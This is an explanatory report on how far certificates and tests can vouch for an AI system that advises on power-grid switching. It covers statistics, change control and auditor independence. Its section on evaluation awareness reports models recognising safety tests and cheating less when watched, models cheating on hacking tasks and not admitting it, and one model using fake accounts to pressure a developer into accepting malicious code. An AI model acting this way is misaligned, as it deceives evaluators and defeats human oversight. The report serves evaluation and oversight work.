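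A certificate for a complete system also covers its safeguards, instructions, tools and permissions, so it comes closest to what the utility needs. But the supplier probably tested the system on a simulated network, so the engineers still would not know whether it reads their own breaker labels correctly.

Certificates for procedures mostly follow ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Auditors read records and interview staff to check that the supplier assigns responsibility for its AI, assesses the risks, monitors its systems and corrects problems. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a follow-up audit every year. A supplier that followed its procedures for finding and fixing faults could pass even if its product misreads alarms. The supplier chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers, so the engineers should check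 that it includes the team that built their system.

| Certificate | Typical evidence | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Test scores for one set of weights | How the model behaves with the utility's data, tools and permissions |
| Complete system | Tests of the product in one configuration | How it behaves at another site or after a change |
| Company procedures | Records and interviews | Whether any particular product works |

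Certifiers of the most capable models still lack agreed standards. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), UK AISI offers to help develop practices that could later inform formal standards, but it does not seek to impose requirements on developers.

### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Suppose testers give the switching system 3,000 independent problems and it never makes a dangerous recommendation. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of passing *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The testers want the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time:

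1. Set (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05.
2. Take logarithms: *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The trial numbers for the drone-ranking model come from this formula. After 3,000 tests of the switching system without a failure, its true failure rate may be well below the limit of 1 in 1,000, but it could also be at that limit, which would mean 1,000 failures in a million actions.

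| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million actions |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 |

A utility that asked for 100 recommendations a day would take 27 years to reach a million. If 500 utilities used the same product at that rate, they would reach a million together in 20 days. A failure rate that looks acceptable to each buyer could therefore mean frequent accidents across a country.

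The tests must also be independent. Running 30 scenarios 100 times each gives 3,000 results. But if the system always passes or always fails a given scenario, those results provide only as much information as 30 tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 10.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Suppose 2% of switching decisions take place during severe storms, the system gets half of those wrong, and the testers included no storms. The system could pass every test and still fail in 1% of real decisions, ten times the maximum rate suggested by 3,000 tests without a failure.

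The assumption fails completely against an intruder, who chooses what the system reads. A model might mishandle only one message in a million, but an intruder who finds that message can send it repeatedly.

### When a model recognises the test

Unlike a pump, some AI models can detect signs that they are being tested. AISI calls it "evaluation awareness" when a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour as a result.

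In December 2026 AISI reported on the tests it runs before developers release their models. In 96% of runs of one alignment test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技, a Chinese technology news site. Alignment tests look for behaviour that the developer did not intend. In an earlier AISI alignment test, described in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had models act as research assistants inside a simulated AI company, then looked for attempts to sabotage safety research.

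The 96% figure does not mean that Mythos 5.2 concluded it was in a test each time, or that its suspicion made it behave better. It also doesn't measure how often the model has the same suspicion in ordinary work. If the model wondered about tests just as often in a control room, it might behave there as it did in testing, but a certifier could no longer assume that it would.

In an earlier round of tests, AISI found that every model could reliably distinguish AISI's test scenarios from records of real use when asked to. Two of the models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, never spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but AISI could not rule out that they behaved differently because they recognised the test.

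Open-weight models are catching up in their ability to recognize safety tests. Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026). Neo Research, the company behind that finding, counted Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models that could tell they were being tested (Constantin, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, 2026).

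There is much less evidence on how awareness changes what a model does. In November a contributor to the online forum LessWrong gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task on which it was known to cheat. When the contributor added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark, the share of runs in which the model cheated fell from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The write-up, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), describes the work as "very tentative", and it covers only one task, chosen because a change seemed likely to show there. But if a certifier's tests contained a similar clue, the certificate would be based on a 7% cheating rate for a model that would cheat 34% of the time at the utility.

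In Anthropic's own audits, 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts and 36% of Opus 5.5 transcripts showed signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result. Without that estimate, a certifier cannot correct the score for this effect.

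The same uncertainty affects apparent improvements. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that, in a simulation, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in about 30%. Anthropic cautioned that the test does not predict real-world behaviour. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models do better because of improved training or because they recognise the test.

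Models can also mistake reality for a test. In July 2026 AISI gave Mythos 5 internet access during a hacking evaluation, and the model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to accept malicious code. A person rejected the code, and investigators found no harm. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A model that made this mistake in a control room might open a live breaker as if it were part of an exercise.

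A high score may not even mean that the model did the task. AISI tested five leading models for cheating on hacking tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Most did not admit it when asked.

The utility can reduce the problem by running the system on live data for several months without letting it act, while engineers compare its recommendations with their own decisions. The model then receives the same inputs as it would in service, so it has fewer clues that it is being tested. This takes longer than a laboratory test, and it cannot show what the model would do once its commands took effect.

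### What makes a certificate out of date?

Even a sound certificate describes the system as it was on the day of the tests. Several kinds of change can make it unreliable.

- **New weights.** METR (2026), an independent evaluator, published its findings on Mythos 5 in June. It had published findings on two successors by November 9, so a three-year certificate could outlast many versions of a model.
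- **Fine-tuning.** Retraining a model on the utility's manuals may change its weights only slightly, but nobody knows whether the old failure rate still applies until someone tests it again.
- **New tools.** Mythos 5 could not have contacted the software developer without internet access.
- **Wider permissions.** A system that only gives advice may later get an account that can operate breakers.
- **Other agents.** A utility's agent might lower the voltage on a line while a battery owner's agent responds by drawing more power. Each could pass its own tests, and together they could still make the line unstable.

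Existing rules differ on which of these changes require a new check. The last column of the table shows how each rule would apply if it covered the switching system and the supplier let that system operate breakers by itself.

| Rule | What triggers a new check | Result for the switching system |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Time: a yearly audit, and renewal after three years | The auditor might not hear of the change for months, and would not test the product |
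| EU AI Act | A substantial modification | Probably a new assessment, which the company does itself |
| Grid standard CIP-010 | Any change to the recorded software baseline | A check if the supplier installs new software, but perhaps none for a new permission |
| US military authority to operate | A significant change, or expiry | Depends on whether the official considers the change significant |
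| US rules for AI medical devices | A significant change outside a plan that the regulator has authorised | A new application, unless the plan included this change |

The medical approach seems best suited to AI. A manufacturer can give the Food and Drug Administration a plan that lists the changes it expects to make and explains how it will test each one. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for systems that keep learning after they go on sale.

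A plan for the switching system might allow monthly retraining on new fault records, as long as each version passed 3,000 test problems. The testers would need new problems each time, because a supplier could otherwise adjust the model until it passed the old ones. Giving the model a new tool or control over a breaker would always require a new certificate. Software can compare the system's tools and permissions with the certified list every night, which is much easier than deciding whether a change is "substantial".

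### Who pays the certifier, and what can it see?

Developers currently either test their own models or choose who does, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). AISI is a partial exception because it belongs to the British government, but it still depends on developers for early access. Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic left AISI out of the model's pre-release testing, the first time it had done so.

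METR's work shows what a careful outsider can do on such terms. For Mythos 5.1, METR had ten business days of access, scores on 212 benchmarks that Anthropic supplied, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR was studying the model's ability to do AI research, so its conclusions would not help a utility much. For Mythos 5.2, METR took no payment and drafted the summary itself, but Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it. METR discloses all this, so readers can judge how far to trust the result.

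The Federation of American Scientists proposes separating the auditor from the customer's money. Under its plan, a federal clearinghouse would:

1. accredit auditors against minimum standards, with direct government oversight;
2. collect fees from the AI companies that opt in;
3. use the fees to support auditors, including new ones;
4. choose which auditor examines which company.

An auditor could then report problems without losing its next contract. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would have the largest developers hire their own licensed testers. The clearinghouse's main weakness is that joining is optional, so a company with something to hide could stay out unless a law or its customers required an audit.

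Government testing can involve conflicting roles too. The June executive order lets the director of the NSA both set the threshold for covered models and decide which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres don't depend on AI developers for money because their agreements with the government restrict their other work.

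The clearinghouse plan draws on company auditing, where the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the firms that audit American companies. Even that older system has trouble measuring audit quality. The largest firms' inspection results improved so sharply in the 2025 cycle that CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) asks whether the figures are believable.

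*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines four levels of assurance, from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous checks that would hold up even if someone tried to deceive the auditor. It finds that the best current assessments still lack features standard in other industries, such as independent auditors who draw extensively on confidential information.

There are also few people to do the work. Speakers at Fathom's *Congressional Briefing* described the field as "dramatically under-resourced". Reports on SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI, raise similar concerns. The law lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the power to verify it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, supports this approach but concludes that California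 must strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) is harsher, warning that without outside verification the state may catch only fairly flagrant violations.

The Carnegie report's list of contributors shows how small the pool of experts is. Since working on the report, one author has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports under the law, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Such moves are legitimate and spread knowledge, but a certifier needs rules for them if its staff may soon work for the companies they examine. A certifier for infrastructure would also have to find people who understand power grids.

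### How the 737 MAX passed

Aviation regulators have far more experience than AI evaluators, yet they approved the Boeing 737 MAX with a fatal flaw in MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down. Boeing had added MCAS to make the plane handle like earlier 737s, and Boeing employees did much of the certification work for the FAA.

The early design let MCAS move the horizontal stabiliser, a control surface on the tail, by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, and only at high speed. In 2016 Boeing extended the software to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The FAA specialists who decided what training pilots needed did not know about the change. They believed that MCAS worked only in rare, high-speed conditions and agreed to leave it out of the pilots' manual. Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognise and correct a malfunction within seconds. In the two crashes, a faulty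 sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS, and the crews could not regain control.

In AI terms, Boeing widened the software's permissions after much of the review, and people relied on an assessment of the narrower version. This was harder to catch because Boeing employees did some of the FAA's certification work. A House committee later found that 39% of those who responded to a 2016 company survey had perceived possible undue pressure. Delegation is hard to avoid when the manufacturer knows the product best, and an AI regulator would depend even more on developers. In 2020 Congress responded by requiring manufacturers to disclose more safety-critical information to the FAA and giving the agency a say in who does its delegated work.

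### Is an imperfect check still worth having?

Despite these limits, supporters of certification can argue that a weak check is better than none, because a supplier that has to submit its product for tests has a reason to fix obvious faults first. At Fathom's briefing, Conrad Stosz of the research organisation Transluce argued that companies respond very quickly to incentives once somebody defines what counts as safe. Such incentives would work best on suppliers, which need customers, and reasonably well on careless operators, but they would not deter an intruder.

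Certification also creates records. After discovering that its models had reached real systems during security tests, Anthropic searched its stored transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review. A second found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. A utility without logs could not do this. If certification required logs, investigators could also see whether the model, its tools or a person caused a breaker to open.

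Finally, a signed statement makes it easier to hold someone responsible. In 2021 the US government charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA's training specialists, and the company agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion in penalties and compensation. Without a certification process, there would have been no statements to prosecute. The case also shows the limits of this liability. A jury acquitted the only Boeing employee to stand trial, and in 2025 a judge dismissed the charge against the company at the government's request.

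These benefits depend on operators keeping their other safeguards, including limits that work whatever the software does. Suppose an uncertified system makes one dangerous recommendation in 200, and engineers who distrust it catch nine out of ten of them. One in every 2,000 recommendations is then both dangerous and missed. The utility replaces the system with a certified one that makes one dangerous recommendation in 1,000, and the engineers stop checking. Twice as many dangerous recommendations now reach the breakers. If the engineers had kept catching nine out of ten, the rate would have fallen to one in 10,000.
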